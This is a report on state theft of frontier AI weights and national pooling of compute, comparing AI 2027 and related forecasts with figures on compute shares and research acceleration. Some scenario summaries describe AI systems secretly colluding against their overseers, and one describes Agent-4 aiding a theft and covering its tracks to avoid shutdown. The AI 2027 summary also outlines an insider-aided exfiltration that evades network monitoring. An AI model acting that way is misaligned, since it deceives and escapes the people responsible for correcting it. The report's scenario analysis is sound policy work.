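# Pooling a nation's AI compute into one project after stealing a frontier model

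## Stolen weights, computing power and the meaning of pooling

In some published forecasts of advanced AI, a government copies a rival country's strongest AI model, then pools the chips, electricity and researchers scattered among its own companies into one project to exploit the copy. Nearly always, China steals the model from the United States, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. Pooling matters because China starts with far less computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. But rival firms divide the American share, so a Chinese project that drew on the whole national stock would be competing with the strongest single American company rather than the much larger American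 industry.

### What a thief gets

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, thousands of chips run text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. When training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file, enough suitable chips and software to run it can use the model. They can also retrain it, for instance on military data or to remove the refusals it was trained to make. The developer cannot monitor a stolen copy or switch it off.

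A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still needs chips to run the model. A small cluster can run a few copies, but running hundreds of thousands around the clock takes an enormous number of chips. The thief also lacks the training data, the code, the notes on which experiments failed and the unfinished successor model, unless they steal those too. The victim still has its own copy and keeps improving it, so the stolen model starts to fall behind from the day of the theft.

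As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. A theft could still have happened, since a competent thief would leave the victim unaware and an embarrassed victim might keep quiet. The defences are also poor. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of December 4 that places both companies at or just below level 3 on the RAND Corporation's five-level scale for protecting weights. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a state.

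### Theft and distillation

Chinese companies have already taken a great deal from American models through distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation as capturing one model's outputs and using them to train another. To collect those outputs, a company asks the model questions as a customer would, but at huge volume.

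The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) over millions of requests since at least late 2024. Many of the requests went through proxy services that hid the customer's location. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, but they do not allege that anyone stole weights.

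A thief gets the original model with every ability intact, and might even get one that the developer has never released. A distiller has to supply its own model and train it to imitate whatever the victim sells. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) illustrates how much ability is lost in distillation with a case where the teacher model was itself Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. That would narrow a tenfold compute shortage but not close it.

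### What the chips are for

Companies that build AI models use compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, in three main ways. They train models, which produces new sets of weights. They run copies of finished models, which engineers call inference, for customers or their own staff. They also test research ideas in small experiments before using them in a full training run.

AI developers usually spend most of their research and development compute budget on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. The smaller Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can study what richer rivals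 have published.

The stolen weights incorporate the results of all those experiments, so the thief saves more than the tenth that went on final runs. To build the next model, though, the thief needs to run its own experiments and then a training run that might take three months, during which the victim is making progress too.

### Why automated research raises the stakes

Automated research is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers, so that a better model speeds up the development of the next one. It makes the stolen weights more valuable, because whoever holds them can run copies of the model as researchers. It also makes chips more valuable, because those copies need chips to run on.

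The best evidence that the effect is real comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It reviewed benchmark scores, training compute and staffing figures, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

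*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists several weaknesses in this estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and many of the tasks have clear right answers, which real work often doesn't. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Still, other evidence also suggests a gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output from the company's Mythos Preview model. People are not good at judging their own productivity, and these people work for the company, but they could have exaggerated a lot and still have seen some gain.

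If the pace of progress doubled, that alone would halve the time before a stolen model became outdated. The victim would need about six months, instead of a year, to build the same lead.

Compute enters through the experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

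Here *L* is research labour, human or artificial, and *C* is the compute available for research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the chips are of little use without those ideas.

Suppose a thief's project has a tenth of the compute of the victim's leading developer and the same number of equally good human researchers. Under the formula, its pace is 0.1 to the power 0.45, or about 35% of the developer's. If copies of the same model, running on each side's own chips, replace the researchers on both sides, a tenth of the compute also means a tenth of the labour. The exponents add up to one, so the project's pace falls from about 35% of the developer's to 10%.

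This toy calculation overstates the larger side's advantage. It assumes that ten times as many AI researchers do ten times as much useful work, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that a team of ten people never does ten times the work of one. It also leaves out whatever the trailing project can learn by copying. But the direction of the effect stays the same even with quite different numbers.

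Cotra's calculation shows how much software progress depends on compute for experiments. Better models come from both better software and growth in training compute, so doubling the overall pace of progress requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute contribute equally to software progress, and compute grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Tadepalli objects that a company with faster researchers would buy more compute for them, and attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI, against METR's 80%. The implication for a thief short of chips is much the same either way, but slightly worse if Tadepalli is right, because more of the speed-up would then have come from research compute, which stolen weights do not supply.

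A country's total computing power is divided among organisations, so it is a poor guide to how fast any one of them can develop AI. If ten companies each hold a tenth of the chips, they will repeat many of one another's experiments in secret, and each will do its own training runs.

### Counting chips of different kinds

Analysts compare projects by converting their chips into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2024. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, converts chips by "total processing performance", which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second at its peak, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is roughly 15,800. Nvidia's later B200 comes to about 2.5 H100-equivalents.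 The forecast excludes chips that score below 4,000, about a quarter of an H100.

A company might own 10,000 H100s, 4,000 B200s and 20,000 older chips that barely meet that minimum. Its 34,000 chips amount to about 25,000 H100-equivalents, with 10,000 from the H100s, 10,000 from the B200s and 5,000 from the older chips.

The unit measures peak arithmetic speed and little else. Running copies of a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, and Dean switches to that measure when estimating how many AI researchers a company could run. The unit also doesn't reflect the work of getting different chips to do the same job. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company took years to make three types of chip interchangeable, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

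Total compute can be much larger than the amount a single project holds. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 10% to 15% of the AI compute running worldwide. The five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but around half of its capacity served its cloud business, and advertising and recommendation systems used part of the rest.

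### Three degrees of pooling

Pooling means putting compute, power and researchers held by separate organisations under the direction of one project. Writers use the word for at least three quite different arrangements.

The loosest form of pooling is a **shared register**. Companies exchange research findings and list their spare capacity in one place, but each owner still decides what its chips do. Under **central allocation**, a government office decides which work runs where, while the chips stay in their owners' buildings. Companies already do something similar through contracts rather than government orders. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from its competitor xAI. The tightest form is a **single site**, where the state takes ownership of the chips and moves them and the researchers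 to one place.

A hypothetical case shows how the three differ. A country has four companies with 50,000 H100-equivalents each, and its government wants to train a successor to a stolen model. One training run takes 9 million H100-equivalent-days. With the register, one company can borrow idle capacity equal to 10,000 chips. Under central allocation, the project gets half of each company's capacity, with the rest left for customers, but a tenth of that half is lost to the inefficiency of working across sites. With a single site, the project gets all the chips, but only after six months of construction and moving, during which they do no useful work.

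| Arrangement | H100-equivalents in use | Set-up | Each run | First run ends | Third run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 50,000 | none | 180 days | day 180 | day 540 |
| Shared register | 60,000 | 10 days | 150 days | day 160 | day 460 |
| Central allocation | 90,000 | 30 days | 100 days | day 130 | day 330 |
| Single site | 200,000 | 180 days | 45 days | day 225 | day 315 |

Although the single site has by far the most compute, it finishes its first run last, behind even the company that pooled nothing, and takes the lead only at the third run. A government should leave the chips where they are if it expects the contest to last a few months, but might move them if it expects the contest to last years. Different guesses about set-up time and friction would make the single site take the lead much earlier or much later.

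The burden also grows from one form of pooling to the next. A register needs some staff and software, and companies may have to disclose secrets to it. Central allocation takes half the capacity away from paying customers, and someone has to compensate the owners or overrule them. For the single site, Dean's 2026 projections of $20,000 and 700 watts per H100-equivalent imply a fleet worth about $4 billion and a steady supply of 140 megawatts at one location. Concentrating the chips there also makes them an easier target for spies and saboteurs.

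The pooled fraction is the share of a country's AI compute that the project can actually use. In the example it is 30% with the register, 45% under central allocation and 100% at the single site. Real countries start with a low fraction. Dean estimated that at the end of 2024 only about a fifth of Chinese-held AI compute was going towards developing advanced general-purpose AI, and several companies were splitting that fifth.

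## How published scenarios combine theft with national pooling

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed story of a country that both pools its compute and steals a frontier model. It is told month by month through two invented companies, the leading American developer OpenBrain and its leading Chinese counterpart DeepCent. China begins merging its AI companies in mid-2026 and steals OpenBrain's model in February 2027. The stolen model therefore goes to a national project that is already under way, rather than being the reason for starting one.

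### China pools first

By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. Its 3 million H100-equivalents are twice what it had a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million added, 450,000 come from smuggled Nvidia chips, 800,000 from Huawei chips and 250,000 from weaker chips that China can still import legally. The 12% forecast is fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 10%.

DeepCent's engineers do impressive work with few chips, but their models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best. The General Secretary, who has long distrusted software companies and preferred manufacturing, gives in to hawks in the Party and nationalises AI research.

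The companies then move through all three degrees of pooling. At first they share only ideas, because each is still finishing earlier work. By the end of 2026 they are sharing weights and dividing up tasks, so that one data centre might train a new model while another generates artificial training data and another runs experiments. Meanwhile the state builds the Centralized Development Zone, a secured site with offices, housing and an enormous data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Within about a year all the best researchers belong to a collective led by DeepCent, and they eventually move to the zone.

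In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the collective starts with almost 50% of China's AI compute, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone. They explain in a footnote why a one-party state wouldn't take everything. Much of the rest runs services across the economy, especially recommending videos and posts, and a lot of it is in small clusters too far apart to be much use. Some companies have also secured large orders of new chips for other purposes and don't want to hand them all over.

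Because the zone fills up with new chips, China can build a single site without switching off working data centres and trucking their contents across the country. The zone can grow only as fast as chips arrive, though. When it opens, it has enough power for the largest single cluster in the world but is at least a year away from having the chips to use it.

By February 2027 the zone holds 40% of China's compute, or 2 million H100-equivalents drawing 2 gigawatts. The 40% comes from China's stock doubling in about a year, with 80% of the new half going to the zone. This is slightly high, because the zone started receiving chips only in mid-2026, when China already had 3 million H100-equivalents, and 80% of the 2 million added since then would be 1.6 million.

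### Steal now or wait

Pooling its chips doesn't stop China from falling behind on algorithms, because its researchers work with weaker models than OpenBrain's. Its intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights.

The agencies have been stealing research secrets for years, but that is much easier than stealing the weights, a file of several terabytes on guarded servers. OpenBrain has reached level 3 on RAND's security scale, about where the *Financial Times* report of December 2026 places the real OpenAI and Anthropic. The agencies think they can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They can take Agent-1, OpenBrain's current model, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it.

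A rough calculation shows the appeal of waiting. Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about 50% faster in early 2026. Its successor, Agent-2, triples the pace by January 2027, a gain of 200%. If the agencies had a four-in-five chance of stealing Agent-1, their expected gain would be 40%. They could expect the same gain from Agent-2 with only a one-in-five chance of stealing it. These odds are invented, and the calculation ignores the months of faster research that an earlier theft would bring. Still, OpenBrain's security would have to improve a great deal to make waiting a mistake.

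The assumed speed-ups no longer look outlandish beside METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic has been improving its models.

In AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China waits until February 2027 to steal a model. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret from the public, but Chinese spies inside the company know what it can do, and Chinese Communist Party leaders order its theft. An appendix describes the operation. The thieves get into 25 servers running the model with an insider's administrator credentials, which the insider may have given up willingly, under pressure or by accident. They copy a different 4% of the model file, about 100 gigabytes, from each server. Each transfer takes less than five minutes but is slow enough to avoid an obvious spike in the data centre's traffic, and the whole operation takes under two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors the network detects something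 unusual, but China still gets the file.

OpenBrain later cuts many of its fast outside connections, so that a similar theft would take more than three months.

### What the theft and the pool do for each other

The pool gives DeepCent enough chips to use Agent-2 as a workforce of automated researchers. China has also cut the zone off from outside networks, so American cyberattacks launched in retaliation do no serious immediate damage.

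Russian spies try to steal the same model but fail because they start too late. They regularly obtain algorithmic secrets from American companies, but these aren't very useful because Russia has no notable AI project of its own.

The stolen model also helps the pool work properly. DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's processing power, spread over a larger number of worse chips of several kinds. Many can't use CUDA, the software programmers normally use to control Nvidia chips, so DeepCent's training code is more complicated, slower and more likely to fail. In AI 2027, Agent-2 fixes most of this within about a month, after which DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans do. That is very quick, but it is more plausible because testing and debugging code is what AI models do best.

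The story always combines the theft with national pooling, so we can't infer from it how much each contributes. But the two have different effects. The theft removes most of DeepCent's six-month lag in one morning. After that, DeepCent's pace depends largely on its compute, and the pool determines how quickly it falls behind again.

By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and moving at half its speed, mainly because it has fewer chips. Six months at half speed would leave DeepCent three months behind if OpenBrain's pace were constant. A two-month gap is plausible because OpenBrain is accelerating, so its most recent two months contain an unusually large part of its progress, and because a remaining spy has been passing its research secrets to DeepCent.

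The compute figures are less consistent. By this point China has 10% of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. The main text says that almost all of China's share now works for DeepCent. But according to a footnote, 60% of it is in the zone, which has grown to 5 million H100-equivalents and 4 gigawatts, and another 15% is at other sites doing less important work for DeepCent. If the total is 75%, OpenBrain has about 2.7 times as much compute as DeepCent, rather than the 2 times it would have if DeepCent used all of China's share. China leaves out the remaining chips because their sites are too exposed to American cyberattacks.

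By then American investigators have caught the last spy. DeepCent has learned the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, but it must now train its own models. Chinese officials discuss stealing again, perhaps by physically breaking into a data centre, and attacking Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. They also raise the idea of an arms control treaty with American diplomats, but make no progress.

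### DeepCent in the two endings

In September 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. Researchers find signs that it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using it, and the story splits in two.

In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and by November DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary, who now fears both American power and Chinese AI, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses. DeepCent's next model is mildly superhuman in early 2028, but OpenBrain's Agent-5 is more capable. The two models secretly agree to support each other against the humans on both sides. They arrange a peace treaty that replaces them with a jointly designed successor, which kills almost everyone in 2030.

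In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a model whose reasoning people can read. The new model makes AI research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. DeepCent does not slow down, and by December 2027 the two companies have models of similar ability.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, DeepCent draws level with OpenBrain but can't keep pace. The American government has already moved most of the compute of OpenBrain's domestic rivals into OpenBrain, which now has five times as much as DeepCent. AI systems do all the research in both countries, so DeepCent can no longer make up for a shortage of chips with talented researchers. By February 2028, OpenBrain's model speeds up research 200 times and DeepCent's 150 times, while American cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow the Chinese project by 40%. China never catches up again.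 Its AI eventually betrays it in a secret deal with OpenBrain's AI, and a coup removes the Communist Party in 2030.

Even with a stolen model and a national pool of compute, DeepCent doesn't pass OpenBrain in either ending. It catches up once, after OpenBrain has given up its best model. The exact figures deserve little weight, since Kokotajlo and colleagues regard their forecast for 2027 as much less certain than their forecast for the period before it. They think progress that year could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than they forecast.

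### How Chinese-language media told the story

Chinese-language news sites covered the AI 2027 forecast almost immediately, but often did not mention the theft or DeepCent. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study published in spring 2025, examined nine items, mostly from the first few days after the forecast's release. One article appeared on both Sina Finance, a large financial news site, and The Paper, a digital newspaper. Its timeline of the forecast, from the world's most expensive AI to the rise of Agent-5, did not mention China.

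A writer on Tencent News also left out the rivalry between OpenBrain and DeepCent, but kept the line about China waking up to AI in mid-2026 and joked that the country had woken up ahead of schedule. On the video site Bilibili, someone posted a 46-minute excerpt, with Chinese subtitles, from a three-hour podcast interview with two of the forecasters. The excerpt ended before the discussion of a race with China.

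Smaller outlets were more open. A blogger named Liu Wei described China, thinly disguised as "East Big", merging its AI research, stealing American weights and being betrayed by its own AI. A post on Juejin, a site for programmers, had 24 views after two weeks and included the theft and even Taiwan under the heading of science fiction.

The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the forecast drew more than 155,000 views. Many users objected to the portrayal of China as the villain, and some dismissed the forecast as semi-science fiction or an attempt to influence American policy. A commenter on the study thought including the theft was a tactical mistake, because Chinese readers were proud of their technology industry and more of them would have kept reading if DeepCent had competed with its own models.

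None of this reveals much about Beijing's plans. The forecast's website stayed open to readers in China, which suggests that writers and editors were censoring themselves. The study proposes watching for more consistent blocking, which it would expect if officials took the race more seriously. But another commenter pointed out that the censors can take months to block even a popular new site, and most of the posts had very few readers.

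### Other ways to tell it

Before *AI 2027*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described how China could take the lead in AI through mobilisation and theft. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that China's path was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, China builds new capacity and doesn't need to merge its companies. He expected the hardest part of assembling the largest future clusters to be industrial construction, especially building the 100 gigawatts of power for a trillion-dollar cluster. In a decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States had. Chinese factories could already make usable AI chips, though Aschenbrenner admitted that no one knew how many they could produce.

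Aschenbrenner thought America's lead in algorithms might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and that China could wipe out this lead by stealing the algorithms. China would gain even more by stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher, which it could use to start its own rapid cycle of self-improvement. If it was also less cautious than the United States, it might reach superintelligence first.

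Theft is central to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, but no one merges China's AI companies. OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind it. The Chinese company DeepCent, more than six months behind, steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 and retrains it as Deep-1.

Agent-4 lets the second Chinese theft succeed and covers the tracks because it expects OpenBrain to discover its real goals and shut it down. It can do this because it handles much of the company's cybersecurity work. At DeepCent, Deep-1 is already running most of the research. It secretly cooperates with Agent-4 and learns enough from it to become nearly as capable. By early November 2027, China leads for the first time.

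It catches up just after the American president orders OpenBrain to stop running Agent-4, much as DeepCent caught up in the slowdown ending only after OpenBrain had made the same choice. The United States then consolidates its companies' compute and narrowly regains the lead by December. Kokotajlo commented that the scenario moves a bit too fast, but that similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

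In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a forum post from April 2025, China pools its resources after a failed attempt to get more chips. The post keeps most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but changes the politics. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, but engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their factory before China can take it, and replacing it will take more than four years. With few new chips to buy, China puts all its resources into one effort to overtake the United States, while the American president limits how many chips OpenBrain may use.

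China also steals weights and research from American laboratories almost whenever it wants, but no single theft changes the course of events. DeepCent uses most of its servers for more than 90 days to train a model called A1, which is somewhat better than the company's best human researcher and gives China an advantage.

DeepCent runs thousands of copies of A1 but gains a disappointing advantage, because the copies think so much alike that together they are only as useful as about ten extraordinarily fast colleagues. Research speeds up threefold before compute runs short. By the end of 2027 China has released A1 to the public, because it is worth more to ordinary businesses than to a secret project. The post is a sketch and offers no evidence for the figure of ten, but any national pool would add much less than its size suggests if extra copies contributed few new ideas.

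In *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, China does not need a stolen model. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Beijing is nationalising AI research by that date, but ChinaTalk still treated a state takeover as one of three hypothetical futures, and most of its staff thought it the least likely.

The story begins when the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, builds GLM 6, a model that can find and exploit software flaws as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. New rules have already given the state first access to every important model, and its security services recognise GLM 6 as a weapon. Two days later the internet regulator summons Zhipu's leaders, who agree after long hours of talks to give the government the full model and the public a weakened one.

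Zhipu gets a lucrative contract and its rivals' compute. The state helps pressure other Chinese developers into signing over chips, both in China and in data centres they rent in Southeast Asia. Those companies keep working, but more slowly, and the regulator occasionally takes their top researchers for what it calls national development consultation. Zhipu still looks like a normal company from outside. In a walled-off part of it, vetted staff who have surrendered their passports build cyber weapons, which Beijing tests on poorly defended countries before targeting Europe.

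Unlike DeepCent's pool, this one is meant to let Beijing keep a powerful model to itself and build weapons on it, and no one in the story expects it to overtake the United States. This kind of pooling is also the easiest to imagine happening quietly, because the chips stay where they are and the companies keep their names. The story involves no theft, although American agencies accuse the real Z.ai of distilling American models.

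Of these writers, only Kokotajlo and colleagues make the theft and the pool depend on each other. The stories in which China catches up or goes ahead all involve American restraint. OpenBrain stops using its best model in two of them, and the president rations its chips in a third. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, China pulls ahead partly by taking risks that the United States won't.

| Scenario | What China pools, and when | Part played by theft | How far China gets |
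|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | No merger; it builds new power and clusters | Central: algorithms or weights | Could overtake a more cautious United States |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Researchers and up to 75% of compute, from mid-2026 | One theft of weights, after pooling begins | Level in December 2027 in one ending; three months behind in the other |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | All available resources, from late 2026 | Routine and secondary | A small lead, then stagnation |
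| AI Futures Project | No pooling described | Central: two thefts in 2027 | A lead of about a month |
| ChinaTalk | Rivals' compute goes to Zhipu, from late 2026 | None | Strong cyber weapons, with no attempt to overtake |

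## The view that pooling would bring the thief level with the victim

In the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, the United States has about five times as much AI compute as China. But rival companies split the American share, so a Chinese project that pooled nearly all of China's compute could still have about as much as the leading American developer.

The AI Futures Project set out this reasoning in a 2025 essay, *Why America Wins*. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China had 15% and everyone else had 10%. Google, probably the American company with the most, had about 15% and didn't use all of it for AI. OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. On those figures, China as a whole had as much compute as Google and more than OpenAI. The AI Futures Project accepts that China could catch up, or even lead, by concentrating its compute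 better than the United States does, but doesn't expect this to happen.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS, sets a lower bar. Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, but thought these totals mattered less than whether one Chinese laboratory could get enough. Harithas compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a country needs a sufficient arsenal rather than an equal one. The largest American training cluster at the time had about 100,000 chips. If China's chips averaged a quarter of an H100 each (a guess for illustration), matching that cluster would take about 9% of them, and matching a cluster of a million H100s would take 87%. Harithas expects the approach to fail in the long run, since a single frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030.

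RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) agrees that China can develop competitive models with less compute, but China would still have less left for trying different approaches and for using AI across its economy. To stay level with an accelerating victim, a thief has to match its research as well as its largest training run, so the comparison below uses all the compute each project controls.

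### How much China would have to pool

The pooled project's compute, as a multiple of the leading developer's, is

$$R = \frac{n \times p \times e}{L}$$

Here *n* is the thief state's share of world compute, *p* is the pooled fraction and *L* is the leading developer's share. The efficiency factor *e* is how much useful work the project gets from each H100-equivalent, relative to what the leading developer gets. H100-equivalents already account for slower chips, so *e* covers other losses, such as poor connections between chips or software that leaves them idle. The two sides are level when *R* is 1.

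*Why America Wins* describes China pooling 10 of its 15 percentage points by 2027, a pooled fraction of two-thirds. It projects that the leading American developer will have 15% to 20% by then. If both sides use their chips equally well, *R* is between 0.5 and 0.67, so the American developer has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute. Without pooling, the American developer would have 15 to 20 times as much compute as DeepSeek if DeepSeek still had 1%.

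Using DeepSeek as the example slightly overstates the effect of pooling, because other Chinese companies have more chips. Dean estimated that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent together owned about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, or more than 2% each on average. The American leader would have roughly seven to nine times as much compute as one of them, although much of their compute serves their existing businesses. Pooling still closes most of that gap.

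Setting *R* to 1 gives the pooled fraction that China needs for parity:

$$p^* = \frac{L}{n \times e}$$

| Leading developer's share | China has 15%, e = 1 | China has 12%, e = 1 | China has 12%, e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 42% | 52% |
| 10% | 67% | 83% | 104% |
| 15% | 100% | 125% | 156% |
| 20% | 133% | 167% | 208% |

If China had 15% of world compute and lost no efficiency by pooling it, it would need every chip to match a developer with 15%. It couldn't match one with 20%, because that would take more than 100% of its chips. Two-thirds of its chips would be enough to match a developer with 10%, and that is the share the essay forecasts China will pool. The essay puts the American leader's share at 10% to 15% at the time of writing. Its forecast of an American lead therefore depends heavily on the leader taking a larger share of the world's chips over the next two years.

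If America has five times China's compute, a fully pooled and equally efficient Chinese project can match the leading American developer only if that developer holds no more than a fifth of the American total. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by a co-author of *AI 2027*, later put the American advantage at ten times and growing. At that ratio, the Chinese project could match the leading developer only if the developer held no more than a tenth.

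### Why the forecasts still have America ahead

Dean projected that the leading developer's compute, with OpenAI as the example, would grow 40-fold between December 2024 and December 2027. The world's stock of AI chips would grow 10-fold, and the developer's share of it would rise from about 5% to 20%. By the end of 2027, Google would have 16% of world compute working on advanced general-purpose AI. xAI, the third-placed American company, would have 12%, the same share as a Chinese national project that pooled the whole country's effort.

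Some of this concentration happens inside companies. Dean estimated that Google owned 21% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, more than China used in total, but put only about 30% of it towards advanced general-purpose AI. In the forecast, that share rises to 90% by 2027. A large company can make this shift by reassigning its own chips, without a merger or a government order.

In Dean's forecast, the leading developer has 9% of world compute while training a model between July 2025 and February 2026, then 14% for the next training period, which ends in March 2027. If China has 13% throughout and uses its chips equally well, the fraction it must pool to reach parity rises from 69% to 108%. So during 2026, the year the forecast has China start pooling, it loses the chance to draw level by pooling alone. That chance may have ended earlier, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI already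 had 10% to 15% of world compute at the end of 2025.

The AI Futures Project describes three of its assumptions as conservative, by which it means favourable to China:

- The United States continues to enforce its export controls poorly.
- China pools almost all of its compute, while the United States pools hardly any.
- Chinese pooling starts in 2026 and is nearly complete by 2027.

Relaxing any of these assumptions widens the American lead. However, the 10% of world compute described as "almost all" of China's 15% is only two-thirds of it. If China pooled 90% of its compute, it would have 13.5% of the world total, and the American developer would have only 1.1 to 1.5 times as much. A modest loss of efficiency on the Chinese side would then matter more than the remaining difference in chips.

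The forecast also assumes that national shares of compute hold steady until the end of 2027. AI Futures Project researchers tentatively estimated that export controls had made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. In 2025, those companies were reportedly spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies. If American buyers paid what Chinese companies would have paid without controls, China was buying roughly a sixth as much compute. That is slightly below the existing ratio of one to five, which suggests that China's share will slowly fall unless smuggling makes up the difference.

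The essay argues that neither more electricity nor a larger pool of researchers would make up for China's missing compute. It says that extra electricity helps only a country with chips to run on it, and predicts that America will find enough power through 2028.

This argument applies to a decisive period in 2027 and 2028. The essay concedes that China would be in a strong position if AI did not begin rapidly improving itself until the 2030s, because China might by then be making large numbers of its own chips. It predicts that America's lead would fall almost to zero by 2030 if export controls were weak. In *AI 2040*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the two governments intervene. Anyone who accepts that date has reason to give the essay's confident title less weight, though the tenfold American advantage reported by Astral Codex Ten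 supports it.

### Why China's share is 12%, 13% or 15%

The documents published with and after *AI 2027* use several figures for China's share of world compute. Most of the variation comes from counting different things.

Dean distinguishes between who owns chips and who uses them. The four large Chinese technology companies owned 9% of world compute at the end of 2024. Dean assumed that Chinese companies also used about half of the 9% of world compute located outside the United States and China, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore, by renting the chips or smuggling them into China. Together, these bring the Chinese share to about 14%. Dean forecasts that this share will stay at roughly 13% through 2027, when 90% of it, or 12% of the world total, will be used for advanced general-purpose AI.

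Dean's summary also gives 12% as China's overall share, and Kokotajlo and colleagues use the figure in the same sense for mid-2026. *Why America Wins* gives a round estimate of 15% for 2024 and describes it as consistent with a survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers. That estimate probably measures the same quantity as Dean's 14%.

Dean's figures for the share of China's compute already used for advanced AI in 2024 are inconsistent. The share is 20% in one passage, or 3% of the world total, and 40% in another, or 2% of the world total. The forecast for 2027 is the same with either set of figures.

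| Forecast | China's share | Pooled fraction | Pooled project's share | Leading developer's share | Leading developer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, for 2027 | 15% | 67% | 10% | 15–20% | 1.5–2 times |
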